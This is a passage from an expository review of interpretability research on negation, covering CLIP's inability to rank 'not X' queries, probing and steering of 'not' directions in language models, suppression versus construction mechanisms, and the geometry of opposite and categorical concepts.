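Hermann and colleagues also asked what vector and matrix "not" would need in a simplified version of an earlier model. In this version, every word has a vector v and a matrix M, and a two-word phrase has the vector M₁v₂ + M₂v₁ and the matrix M₁ + M₂. For "not" to invert the value of any word that follows, its vector must be zero and its matrix must do the inverting. But they also wanted negation to leave the other word's matrix unchanged, which requires the matrix for "not" to be zero. This contradiction rules out this simple way of combining words, but it doesn't apply directly to transformers, which can combine words in other ways.

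### A proof that CLIP cannot represent negation

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both output vectors of length 1, and the model scores how well a caption matches an image by the dot product of their vectors. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Is CLIP ideal?* that search engines built on CLIP return yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". They argue that better training can't solve the problem, because no arrangement of such vectors could handle both basic matching and negation.

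Their proof concerns a simplified world of M mutually exclusive concepts, such as chair and penguin, with one image and one caption for each. Let i(x) be the image vector for x, t(x) the text vector and t(¬x) the text vector for "not x". Basic matching requires an image to fit its own caption better than another's. Kang and colleagues add three conditions for negation:

- t(x) · t(¬x) < t(y) · t(¬x): "not a chair" is less similar to "chair" than to "penguin".
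- i(x) · t(¬x) < i(x) · t(y): a picture of a chair fits "not a chair" less well than it fits "penguin".
- t(x) · t(y) < t(¬x) · t(¬y): "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar than "chair" and "penguin", because many things are neither.

The detailed proof replaces the first two with slightly different versions. "Not a chair" must fit a picture of a penguin better than a picture of a chair, and the penguin picture must fit "not a chair" better than it fits "chair".

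1. The concepts are all equally distinct, so every pair should be equally similar. Kang and colleagues therefore spread the vectors as evenly as possible, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when M is 3. Each pair then has similarity −1/(M − 1), and the vectors add up to zero.
2. To place "not x", they maximise its total similarity to the images of everything else, minus its similarity to the image of x. This quantity is t(¬x) · (S − 2i(x)), where S is the sum of all the image vectors. Since S is zero, the maximum is at t(¬x) = −i(x), which is reversal.
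3. The same applies to "not y". The two minus signs cancel, so t(¬x) · t(¬y) = i(x) · i(y) = −1/(M − 1).
4. The similarity between "chair" and "penguin" is also −1/(M − 1). The third condition requires the negated pair to be more similar than that, so it fails.

Step 2 is the weak point. The conditions are inequalities, and nothing in them requires "not x" to maximise that particular quantity. Without this requirement there is a counterexample. Let the image and text vectors of each concept coincide, let n be a vector of length 1 at right angles to all of them, and set

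t(¬x) = 0.8n − 0.6t(x)

This vector also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With three evenly spaced concepts, "not a chair" scores −0.6 with the chair picture and 0.3 with the penguin picture, while "chair" scores −0.5 with the penguin picture. The similarity of "not a chair" and "not a penguin" is 0.64 − 0.18 = 0.46, well above the −0.5 between "chair" and "penguin". All the inequalities hold in both versions. The formula combines two of the five operations, a shared "not" vector and a weakened reversal.

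A critic could also reject some of the conditions. The first requires "not a chair" to be further from "chair" than from "penguin", which conflicts with the idea that a negated phrase is still about its subject. The second also seems too strict, since "not a chair" and "penguin" are both false captions for a picture of a chair, and it isn't obvious which is worse. The replacement versions are easier to accept because they compare true captions with false ones.

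Kang and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, "not a chair" should score close to 1 with every picture that has no chair in it. This is impossible if the image vectors add up to zero. The vectors for the other pictures then add up to −i(chair), so no caption can have an average similarity to them above 1/(M − 1), where M is the number of concepts. With 1,000 concepts this limit is about 0.001, whereas "penguin" scores 1 with its own picture. A single dot product can therefore rank the pictures correctly for "not a chair", but it can't give all the pictures without a chair high scores.

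### The "not" signal in CLIP's text vectors

CLIP could also fail at negation because of its training. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out that captions with negation are rare in its training data, and that training seldom contrasts "a dog on the grass" with "a dog not on the grass". They tested whether the text encoder still represents negation. They took 4,000 image captions, had a language model negate each one in varied wording, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the captions. In three CLIP models, the probe distinguished the original captions from the negated ones with at least 99% accuracy at the fourth layer.

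The probe only had to predict whether a caption contained a negation. A direction that responds to words like "no" and "without" would be enough for that, even if the encoder had lost the information about what was negated.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked at individual concepts in one CLIP model. For each object category X they calculated the shift from "X" to "not X":

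Δ = t(not X) − t(X)

The shifts had an average length of 0.31, compared with 1 for the text vectors. They were consistent, with a mean cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. If we scale every shift to length 1, roughly 62% of its squared length lies along one common direction. The shifts also tended to point the right way: when used alone to score images, they gave the image without X the higher score in 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

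But for the full query "no X", an image without X outscored an image with X in only 11.2% of pairs. The rankings for "a X" and "no X" were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. The reason is that the score is a sum:

t(not X) · v = t(X) · v + Δ · v

Here v is the image vector. Alshehri and colleagues found that Δ contributed an average of −0.017 for images with the concept and +0.008 for images without it. Suppose that a picture with a cat scores 0.26 for "cat" and a picture without one scores 0.20. With these average contributions, their scores for "not a cat" would be 0.243 and 0.208. The negation narrows the gap, but the picture with the cat still scores higher.

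Lengthening the common part of Δ wouldn't solve this, because it changes an image's score by the same amount for "not a cat" as for "not a dog". A useful shift has to lower the scores of cat pictures in the first case and dog pictures in the second. In another test that supports this, they removed the component along the plain concept from each negated phrase's vector and scored images with the remainder. The remainders pointed in similar directions for all concepts. They ranked images without the concept higher in 65% of pairs, but in only 51% after they were shuffled between concepts, so the useful part of each remainder was specific to its concept.

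Increasing the weight of the right remainder raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to about 66%. This failed for "neither A nor B", whose remainder gave higher scores to images that contained both things. Fine-tuning on negated or otherwise contrasting captions also did little to raise the score. In five models fine-tuned this way, the image without X scored higher for "no X" in 9.3% to 19.0% of pairs. These failures are compatible with the impossibility argument but don't confirm it. CLIP has something like the counterexample's shared vector n, but it keeps the concept's own component with a positive sign.

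A shared direction may be more useful inside the encoder, where later layers can combine it with information about the concept. Sammani and colleagues steered every layer of the text encoder along their probe's direction and tested this on 900 simple queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. Three vision-language models judged whether the top image matched the query and did not show what the query excluded. According to the largest judge, steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3%, while a CLIP model fine-tuned on 12 million examples reached 53.1%. The two smaller judges rated the fine-tuned model slightly higher. The gain suggests that the direction does more than detect negative words, although nearly half of the top results were still wrong.

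Alshehri and colleagues negated the score instead of the vector. They converted the score for "X" into a value p between 0 and 1 and used 1 − p for "no X", as fuzzy set theory does for "not". Images without X then scored higher in 88.7% of pairs. The rule passes the double-negation test because 1 − (1 − p) = p, but it needs a separate method to identify which concept the query negates.

Using only these concept scores also loses the rest of the query. On a benchmark of short logical captions, this method reached 89.4% accuracy, against 85.5% for one that added the scores to CLIP's original score as a correction. But on longer, more natural queries with negation, it ranked the correct image in the top five 34.5% of the time, against 50.8% for the correction method. Alshehri and colleagues attribute the difference to details such as the scene and its layout, which the original score takes into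 account.

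## How do language models compute "not"?

A language model's later layers can combine a signal for "not" with information about whatever the text negates, which CLIP's final score cannot do. Three studies from 2026 trace how this happens. Adding "not" shifts a model's answer scores in the right direction almost every time, but often too little to change the answer. A single direction can also switch negation on or off in several languages. It is less clear whether the models compute what "not a gas" covers or just drop "gas" and use a familiar substitute.

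### Responding to "not" without changing the answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. Base models are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The models had to continue prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". The dataset has 648 prompts (162 questions in four wordings each), and each is paired with an affirmative prompt such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". For each pair, the researchers picked one correct answer to the affirmative prompt ("frog") and one to the negated prompt ("dog").

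They counted a prompt as correct if the right answer scored higher than the wrong one. Accuracy was between 91.8% and 96.5% on affirmative prompts and between 45.2% and 57.6% on negated prompts, where guessing would give 50%. But in 95.1% to 97.8% of pairs, "dog" gained on "frog" when the prompt changed from affirmative to negated. They call this share sensitivity.

The two results are compatible because accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, while sensitivity depends only on whether the gap moves in the right direction. Suppose the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog" is −6 on the affirmative prompt and −1 on the negated one. "Frog" then goes from being about 400 times as likely as "dog" to less than 3 times as likely. This pair counts in full towards sensitivity, as it would with even a tiny gain, but the negated answer is still wrong. Still, when Zhou and colleagues repeated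 the measurement 500 times with randomly chosen answer words, the average gain for the real answers was larger than chance would explain in every model (p < 0.002).

Part of the problem is attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt negates it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could use information only from itself and the first token, a start marker with no content. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking attention from layer 17 of 32 raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The best results for the six models were between 64.2% and 68.7%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention can't be the whole explanation.

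Zhou and colleagues tested whether scores near 50% mean that the models are guessing, using saved versions of one model, OLMo-2, from different stages of its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing alone would not explain the early fall. The pattern fits a model that first learns which words go with "amphibian" and only later learns, in part, to override those associations.

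The problem also affects newer models that can follow instructions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". The pairs come from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and the negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Each of eight models repeated its answer to the negated question in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the negation. The rate was 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

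When the models did change their answer, between 87.2% and 97.8% of the new answers were of the right type, such as another city. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Some repetition could also occur because the questions are odd. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

### The route from "not" to the answer

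In "An animal that is not an amphibian is", the model predicts the answer at the last "is", so information about "not" has to reach that word. In both studies, much of it passes through the words that "not" applies to.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a direction that separates negated prompts from affirmative ones in the activations at the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, they could tell the two apart almost perfectly. As with the CLIP probes, a direction that only detects the word "not" would be enough to do this, but the result does show that information about the "not" has reached "amphibian" by that layer.

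They then blocked attention at the end of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so attention there seems to carry the negation to the end of the prompt. Blocking it around layer 17 improved accuracy, which fits the earlier finding about late attention, and blocking it in much later layers made little difference. Patching in attention outputs from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers, in both Llama and Mistral-7B.

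Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" affects the answer in Gemma 3-12B, using only cases where the model successfully changed its answer. They replaced the information that attention carried between two groups of tokens with what it carried when the question had no "not". They then measured how much of the change in the gap between the new and original answers' scores this reversed. A result of 100% would mean that the path between those tokens accounts for the whole effect.

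The direct path from "not" to the end of the prompt accounted for only 1.3%. The path from "not" to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", accounted for 15.1% at layers 8–11. The path from those words to the end of the prompt accounted for 21.9% at layers 22–25. These figures suggest an indirect route, but each comes from a separate intervention, so they don't prove that the information follows one chain.

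Negation shifts the activation at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question is. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the activation for each original question from the activation for its negated version, then averaged these shifts to get what they call the negation signal. This signal is a difference of means, with negated questions as the examples and the same questions without negation as the contrast set. At layer 22, the individual shifts had an average cosine of 0.853 with the negation signal.

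Subtracting the signal from the activation at the end of a negated prompt tests whether the model uses it. In Gemma 3-12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The table gives the results for four models at one layer each, with the signal subtracted once at its natural strength.

| Model | Original answer, no intervention | Original answer, signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
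| Gemma 3-12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |

Removal had no clear effect in Llama and a modest one in Qwen. This may be partly because the table uses layer 24 for both models, while the intervention shifted the answer scores most at layer 13 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The evidence that a model relies on such a signal is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for language models in general.

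### Switching negation on and off across languages

If the shift is similar for many questions, adding it to an affirmative sentence might negate the sentence. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They wrote 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each language, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 150 pairs, using the activations at the start of the predicate ("finish"). They then asked six models to translate other sentences, and added or subtracted the direction at every token of the sentence being translated.

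A translation counted as a success only if it switched between affirmative and negated, was in the right language and otherwise kept its content. When the direction and the sentences came from the same language, adding the direction negated the translation in 60% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it removed the negation in 74.5% to 100%. Random directions of the same length typically added no negations and removed them in at most 8% of cases.

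Directions from one language also worked on the others. For the six models, the average success rate across languages ranged from 80.0% to 95.1% for adding negation and from 79.7% to 94.7% for removing it. In the three models the researchers tested further, the English direction worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian at least 85% of the time. It was less reliable on 216 longer sentences from an existing translation dataset, where the success rate for adding negation ranged from 58.4% to 95.4%.

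The interventions are stronger than ordinary negation. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the direction by 2, 4 or 6 and used separate sentences to choose the best value. At layer 4 of Gemma 3-4B, adding the English direction negated 9.2% of English sentences at strength 2, 96.9% at strength 4 and 67.3% at strength 6. These results show that the direction can control negation, but not that "not" normally shifts activations by the same amount.

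The directions from different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82 after the researchers removed one coordinate from each Gemma direction. In Gemma 3-4B and 12B, this coordinate made up 84% to 93% of the direction's squared length and raised the average cosine between languages to about 0.96. Without it, the averages were 0.64 and 0.67. Removing it barely changed the steering results, so it seems to have nothing to do with negation. The cosine of 0.853 that Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma 3-12B could be inflated for the same reason, since they don't describe a similar correction. Their removal experiments don't depend on that figure.

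Nguyen and colleagues also found that a single SAE latent could control negation. They used only English sentences to select one latent in each of three models. In Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, steering with the latent's vector succeeded at least 91% of the time in all four languages, whether it added or removed negation. In Llama 3.1-8B, success rates ranged from 57.1% to 92.0%.

The three latents are active on different tokens. The Gemma latent is active mainly on the negation word, such as "not", the French "pas" or the Vietnamese "không". The Llama latent is active mainly on other tokens in negated sentences, such as the verb or the full stop, and the Qwen latent is active on both. A researcher who looked only at where the latents are active might give them different names, although their vectors have similar effects.

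The Chinese sentences offer some evidence that the direction for adding and removing "not" does more than produce that word. In 44 translations from Chinese into English, the models expressed the negation with an antonym or a negative prefix instead of "not". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of the 44 (68.2%), for example by changing "unclear" to "clear" and "rarely" to "often".

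This doesn't mean that "unclear" contains the same negation vector as "not clear". The researchers applied the direction to Chinese sentences that contained an explicit negation word, so the model may have lost the negation before it chose an English word. Testing whether the direction also covers words like "unclear" would require using them in the sentences to be translated. Nguyen and colleagues leave prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" to future work.

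### A direction for "not" is not a direction for "not a gas"

The directions in these studies are for the operator "not", which can apply to almost any concept. To see what they leave out, let a(Y) be the activation for some concept Y and a(not Y) the activation for its negation. As with CLIP's text vectors, we can split the shift between them into a shared part and a part specific to Y:

a(not Y) − a(Y) = n + r(Y)

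Here n is the average shift over many concepts, and r(Y) is the remainder. Averaging keeps n and removes the r terms, since they average to zero by definition. A high score on n therefore indicates that a text is negated, but not whether it says "not a gas" or "not in Asia". (It doesn't indicate whether the text is true either, and directions for truth have their own problems with negation.)

It may seem odd that adding the same n can turn "finish" into "not finish" and "happy" into "not happy". This works because n doesn't have to specify the result. The activation still contains the original concept, and later layers can combine the two. Suppose that g is 1 if the text is about gases and 0 otherwise, and that s is 1 if the text is negated and 0 otherwise. An artificial neuron could compute

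max(0, g + s − 1)

which is 1 only for "not a gas", and then add a vector for "solid" to the activation. Another neuron could do the same for Asia and "America".

Without a step of this kind, "not" would raise the score of "solid" by the same amount after "gas" as after "amphibian". CLIP's shared shift has the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that "not" by itself carries no information about the answer, so a model can't find the answer by adding up the words that "not" and "amphibian" each promote.

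So how could a researcher find a direction for "not a gas" in particular? The obvious contrast sets don't isolate it. If we compare "not a gas" with "gas", we get n + r(gas), which is mostly n when the shifts for different concepts are similar. If we compare "not a gas" with other negated phrases, n cancels, but much of what remains may simply be the topic of gases. We have to compare two differences instead:

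r(gas) = [a(not gas) − a(gas)] − average of [a(not Y) − a(Y)]

If r(gas) is zero at some layer, and the same is true for other concepts, the layer represents "not" and "gas" separately and hasn't combined them. If r(gas) isn't zero, negating "gas" has an effect at that layer that negating other concepts doesn't. The three studies mostly measure n or the effects of whole components, not r.

### Suppressing Y or constructing "not Y"

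Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is". In suppression, the model would raise the scores of words for animals and then lower the scores of amphibians. In construction, it would form a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself raises the scores of words such as "mammal". Earlier studies had found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which supports suppression.

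To test both ideas, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of attention at the end of the prompt, in layers 10–18. They recorded the ten tokens that attention promoted most in each layer and had another language model judge whether any were related to "not Y". In more than 80% of examples, at least one token was related, such as "solid" for "not a gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They used the same method to look for words related to Y among the most suppressed tokens, and found some in more than 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". In Llama, both effects were most common at layer 14, where blocking attention had reduced accuracy the most. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms, but that construction contributes more.

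The criterion behind the 80% figure is easy to meet, because one match among 90 tokens (ten in each of nine layers) is enough. The instructions for the judging model also listed "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean" as examples of valid evidence. The comparison with 30% is hard to interpret too, because the judge could accept antonyms, incompatible properties and anything else that strongly implies "not Y", so far more words can count as related to "not Y" than to Y. The counts also come only from negated prompts, so they don't show how often attention promotes "solid" when the prompt contains "gas" without "not".

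Zhou and colleagues also looked for SAE latents in later layers that might turn this signal into an answer. They checked about 50 latents for each of 20 prompts by hand and could interpret 13, covering 8 prompts, so the examples are suggestive but few. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

Yoon and colleagues also found both suppression and promotion. In Gemma 3-12B, some attention heads retrieve the original answer by attending to the word that identifies it, such as "Spain". They attend to it less under negation. When the model changed its answer, one head in layer 31 reduced its attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads attend more to the words for the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and promote many answers of that type. Certain neurons in the multilayer perceptrons then promote a particular replacement,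 such as "Paris".

The researchers tested these components by resetting them to the values they have without the negation. Resetting five heads moved the answer scores 21.4% of the way back to where they would be without "not", and resetting 256 neurons moved them 24.7%. Resetting both groups moved the scores 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% for random components, so the selected components account for only about a third of the effect.

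Another experiment suggests that suppression may contribute more than Zhou and colleagues' percentages imply. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in the 256 neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the replacement fell by 1.06. A component can therefore raise the replacement's log-probability relative to the original answer's while lowering both.

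Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to late attention that promotes the un-negated answer, whereas Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction for "not" is too weak. When Gemma 3-12B repeated its answer, the layer-31 head still reduced its attention to the answer's source, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Strengthening the changes in selected heads and neurons altered 42.4% of the repeated answers. Both explanations may be right, since the outcome depends on how strong the correction is relative to whatever supports the original answer.

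### A complement or a habitual substitute?

The more serious disagreement is about what the models promote. Zhou and colleagues think that the model constructs a representation of "not a gas". Yoon and colleagues find that their models tend to promote certain replacement answers, which don't reliably depend on the answer that the question excludes.

Part of their evidence is that the neurons that promote replacements tend to promote similar candidates within a category, such as cities, even when the original answers differ. The researchers also used Distributed Alignment Search to find two small sets of directions in the activations. Swapping an activation's components along the first set changes the category of the answer, and swapping them along the second changes which member of the category the model prefers. Negation mostly preserved the category but shifted the preferred member in a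 similar direction for different questions, towards the answer the model most often gave to negated questions in that category.

A model whose favourite answer is "Paris" does well when the question excludes Madrid but worse when it excludes Paris. Yoon and colleagues found that, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often if the original answer was also their favourite replacement. Training can make the problem worse. Fine-tuning Gemma 3-12B on examples of acceptable replacements raised the rate at which it changed its answer from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer was not its favourite replacement, but lowered the rate from 34.2% to 18.8% when it was.

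These results don't directly contradict the finding that models promote "solid" for "not a gas". The complement of "gas" within states of matter includes both "solid" and "liquid". The model might promote "solid" because it worked out what remains once gases are excluded, because it learned that "solid" often appears near "gas", or because it favours "solid" in any question about states of matter. "America" for "not in Asia" is ambiguous in the same way, since Africa and Europe are not in Asia either.

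Both findings could also be correct for the prompts each study used. Zhou and colleagues' prompts name the excluded concept, so the model can combine "not" with "gas" as soon as it reads the phrase. But "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid. In Gemma 3-12B, the effect of negation reaches the end of the prompt mainly at layers 22–25, while the paths from words such as "Spain" matter most at layers 28–31. Negation may therefore arrive before the model has retrieved the answer it should exclude. If so, the signal at that stage can't be specific to Madrid, and the model may have only a general preference for some other city.

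Settling the question for "not a gas" would require varying the excluded concept within a small category and recording every member that the model promotes. The table shows what each account predicts for solids, liquids and gases, assuming for illustration that the favourite is "solid" and its partner is "liquid".

| Account | "Not a gas" | "Not a liquid" | "Not a solid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement within the category | solid, liquid | solid, gas | liquid, gas |
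| A learned partner for each word | solid | solid | liquid |
| One favourite for the category | solid | solid | solid |

Finding "solid" among the promoted words for "not a gas" fits all three rows. "Not a solid" is the best test for a fixed favourite, because "solid" is then the wrong answer. The complement account doesn't require equal scores. A model might reasonably promote "solid" more than "liquid" if solids are more likely in the context, as it would if "not X" were an average of likely alternatives. The important evidence is whether the promoted words change in the right way when the excluded concept changes.

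Invented words would give a cleaner test. If a box in the prompt contains a dax, a wug and a fep, and the model has to name an item that is not the dax, it can't rely on a partner for "dax" learned in training. It could still answer correctly by naming the last item in the list, so the order would have to vary.

One would also need to test whether the promoted words affect the answer. Blocking attention around layer 14 lowers accuracy, but it removes everything attention brings to the end of the prompt, not only "solid". A more targeted test would isolate r(gas), the part of the shift specific to "gas", and add it to a prompt about states of matter that contains neither "not" nor "gas". If r(gas) encodes the complement, the scores of "solid" and "liquid" should both rise relative to the score of "gas". If only the score of "solid" rises, a learned partner is the better explanation.

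### Negated adjectives in the human brain

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with accounts of human negation in which people first represent the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. But they cite later work suggesting that the two steps need not happen in strict order.

For comparison, *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) found in recordings of human brain activity that negation weakens an adjective's representation without turning it into its opposite. If "hot" is at 1 on a scale and "cold" is at −1, inversion would put "not hot" at −1, whereas mitigation would put it somewhere between "hot" and the middle, perhaps at 0.4.

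Zhou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the brain constructs negated representations, but a weaker version of "hot" fits suppression at least as well, because it doesn't require a separate representation of "not hot". The study is also hard to compare with the results for language models, because Zuanazzi and colleagues studied the representation of the adjective itself, while much of the evidence from the models concerns the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. A model could weaken "hot" at the adjective and still promote "cold" or "warm" later.

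*"Not" in the brain and behavior* (2024), a commentary on the study, points out that the method is best suited to adjectives that have a scale and a clear opposite. "Not hot" has a natural place between "hot" and "cold", but it isn't obvious which adjective "not luminous" should be compared with, or what label a decoder should give to "not touch".

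## Is the opposite of a concept the reverse of its direction?

Reversing a direction gives the opposite concept if the direction came from comparing the two opposites. If it came from comparing the concept with everything else, reversing it makes the concept less likely without favouring any particular alternative. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activations, so they can split a single axis from cold to hot into one latent for "cold" and another for "hot". Newer designs allow negative activations, but researchers who checked what the positive and negative sides of these latents stand for almost never found opposites.

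### Pairs such as king and queen

"King" and "queen" differ in gender and in little else, as do "man" and "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch used counterfactual pairs like these in their earlier paper to define a direction for the change from male to female. They worked with the unembedding, which has one vector g(y) for each output token y, and took

v = g(queen) − g(king)

Every pair should give the same direction. Adding that direction to the model's final activation should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" but shouldn't affect choices that can vary independently, such as whether the next word is English or French.

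The sign of v depends only on which word in the pair is subtracted from the other, so, as with cats and non-cats, we learn nothing about the model by reversing it. We can, however, test whether different pairs give similar directions. The subtraction also cancels the origin, so this axis has no natural zero at which to place a word like "chair". The reverse of "female" is therefore "male" rather than "not female", which would also cover chairs.

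### Concepts without a counterpart

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) treat "is an animal" differently from the change from male to female, because a dog has no counterpart that differs only in not being an animal. They look for a vector ℓ that, when added to the final activation, makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of any two animal words or any two non-animal words.

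Adding ℓ changes the gap between the output scores of "dog" and "cat" by ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat)). Under this requirement the gap has to stay the same, so the change must be zero, and "dog" and "cat" have the same score on ℓ. The same argument applies to "oak" and "chair". All animals therefore share one score and all non-animals share another, and we can place the origin so that every non-animal scores 0 and every animal scores some positive number b.

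The origin now has a meaning, since a score of 0 stands for "not an animal". No word has a negative score, so the reverse of ℓ doesn't point toward any group of words. The scores also can't reflect typicality, because a robin and a chicken would be birds to exactly the same degree. Park and colleagues expect the scores in trained models to cluster around 0 and b rather than match them exactly.

They also show that the direction for a contrast between two such concepts is the difference of their vectors. The change from plant to animal, for example, is ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant). This gives two ways to steer away from animals. In the invented example below, the first intervention subtracts enough of ℓ(animal) to divide the weight of each animal word by 6. The second subtracts the same amount of the contrast, which also multiplies the weight of each plant word by 6. (The weights are then rescaled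 to add up to 100%.)

| Next word | Before | Subtract "animal" | Subtract "animal minus plant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 40% | 13% | 7% |
| cat | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| oak | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| chair | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Subtracting the "animal" direction gives something close to a negation. Animal words become less likely and the other words keep their relative probabilities, so "chair" is still three times as likely as "oak". Subtracting the contrast between the two concepts ("animal" minus "plant") makes plant words in particular more likely. Similarly, subtracting "hot" moves the output towards "not hot", while subtracting "hot" minus "cold" moves it towards "cold".

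Park and colleagues estimated such vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In the model Gemma-2B, they computed each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words mostly scored close to b, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

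Park and colleagues also tested how adding the contrast from plant to animal affects the output. It raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the gap between reptiles and mammals by only −0.06. At this last step the scores are a linear function of the activation, so subtracting the same vector must reverse the signs of these changes. This may not hold in earlier layers, whose geometry they say is an open question.

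### Why opposites can be at right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won a prize at a workshop in 2024. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, criticised the paper and described running its code on two new sets of words. One set contained emotions, grouped under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. The other contained five groups of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

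According to the post, the vectors for joy and sadness should point in roughly opposite directions, but in the plots they were nearly at right angles. The nonsense groups also produced right angles. The post concludes that a method that makes opposites look as if they are at right angles is a poor tool for studying models and makes steering in both directions impossible.

The definition helps explain the result for joy and sadness. A sad word isn't joyful, so its score for joy is 0, the same as for "chair", rather than negative. In the two-number network from the first section, hot words are at (1, 1), cold words at (−1, 1) and unrelated words at (0, 0). The vector for "hot" has to give 0 for both cold and unrelated words, which makes it (1, 1). By the same reasoning, the vector for "cold" is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 + 1 = 0, so they are at right angles. They have the same temperature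 component and opposite warmth components, and the contributions of these components to the dot product cancel in this example. With other numbers, the angle would be different.

Steering in both directions is still possible using the difference between the two vectors, which is (2, 0) and points from cold to hot. For emotions, this would be the vector for joy minus the vector for sadness.

The nonsense groups are a more serious problem. In a high-dimensional space, almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles. With 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.02. A right angle is therefore weak evidence that a model has organised two concepts meaningfully.

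Park and colleagues ran controls for a narrower prediction, that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is at right angles to the step from it to a narrower one, such as "mammal". When they replaced "animal" with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from 0, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain the right angles. But shuffled vectors still gave right angles, because every word on the list for "mammal" was also on the list for "animal". When the researchers instead drew a separate 70% of the words for each concept, the real vectors stayed at right angles but the shuffled ones did not. This supports the prediction about broad and narrow concepts but doesn't test opposites.

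The post makes a similar objection to another result. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, as a simplex, a shape with one category's vector at each corner. Three categories form a triangle, and larger sets form the equivalent shape in more dimensions. The nonsense groups formed simplices too, which is unsurprising because any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle. The scores of held-out words are better evidence, since there is no reason to expect a vector computed from random words to give another random word a high score.

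### Six ways of not being Monday

"Not Monday" could mean any of the other six days, and none of them is the opposite of Monday. The meaning of the reverse of a "Monday" direction therefore depends on how the model arranges the days. They could all be equally far from each other, which takes six dimensions, or they could lie on a circle in calendar order, as they do in some models. The table gives each day's score on the reverse of Monday's vector, with the origin at the centre of the seven days and all vectors of length 1.

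| Day | Evenly spaced | On a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1 | −1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.17 | −0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 0.17 | 0.90 |

If every day is equally far from every other, the reversed Monday vector works as a score for "not Monday", because the other six days tie. If the days lie on a circle, the reversed vector points between Thursday and Friday, and Tuesday gets a negative score although it is just as much "not Monday" as Thursday is. The circle also can't meet Park and colleagues' requirement that all the other days score the same, because days with equal scores lie on a straight line, and a straight line crosses a circle at two points at most.

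Steering to the full reverse of Monday's vector also overshoots in both arrangements. The seven vectors add up to zero, so the average of the other six is −1/6 times Monday's vector, and the full reverse is six times as far from zero. On the circle, this leads to the end of the working week, and with even spacing it leads to a point where there is no day.

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) replaces the single direction with a larger object for concepts of this kind. An affine subspace consists of all the points

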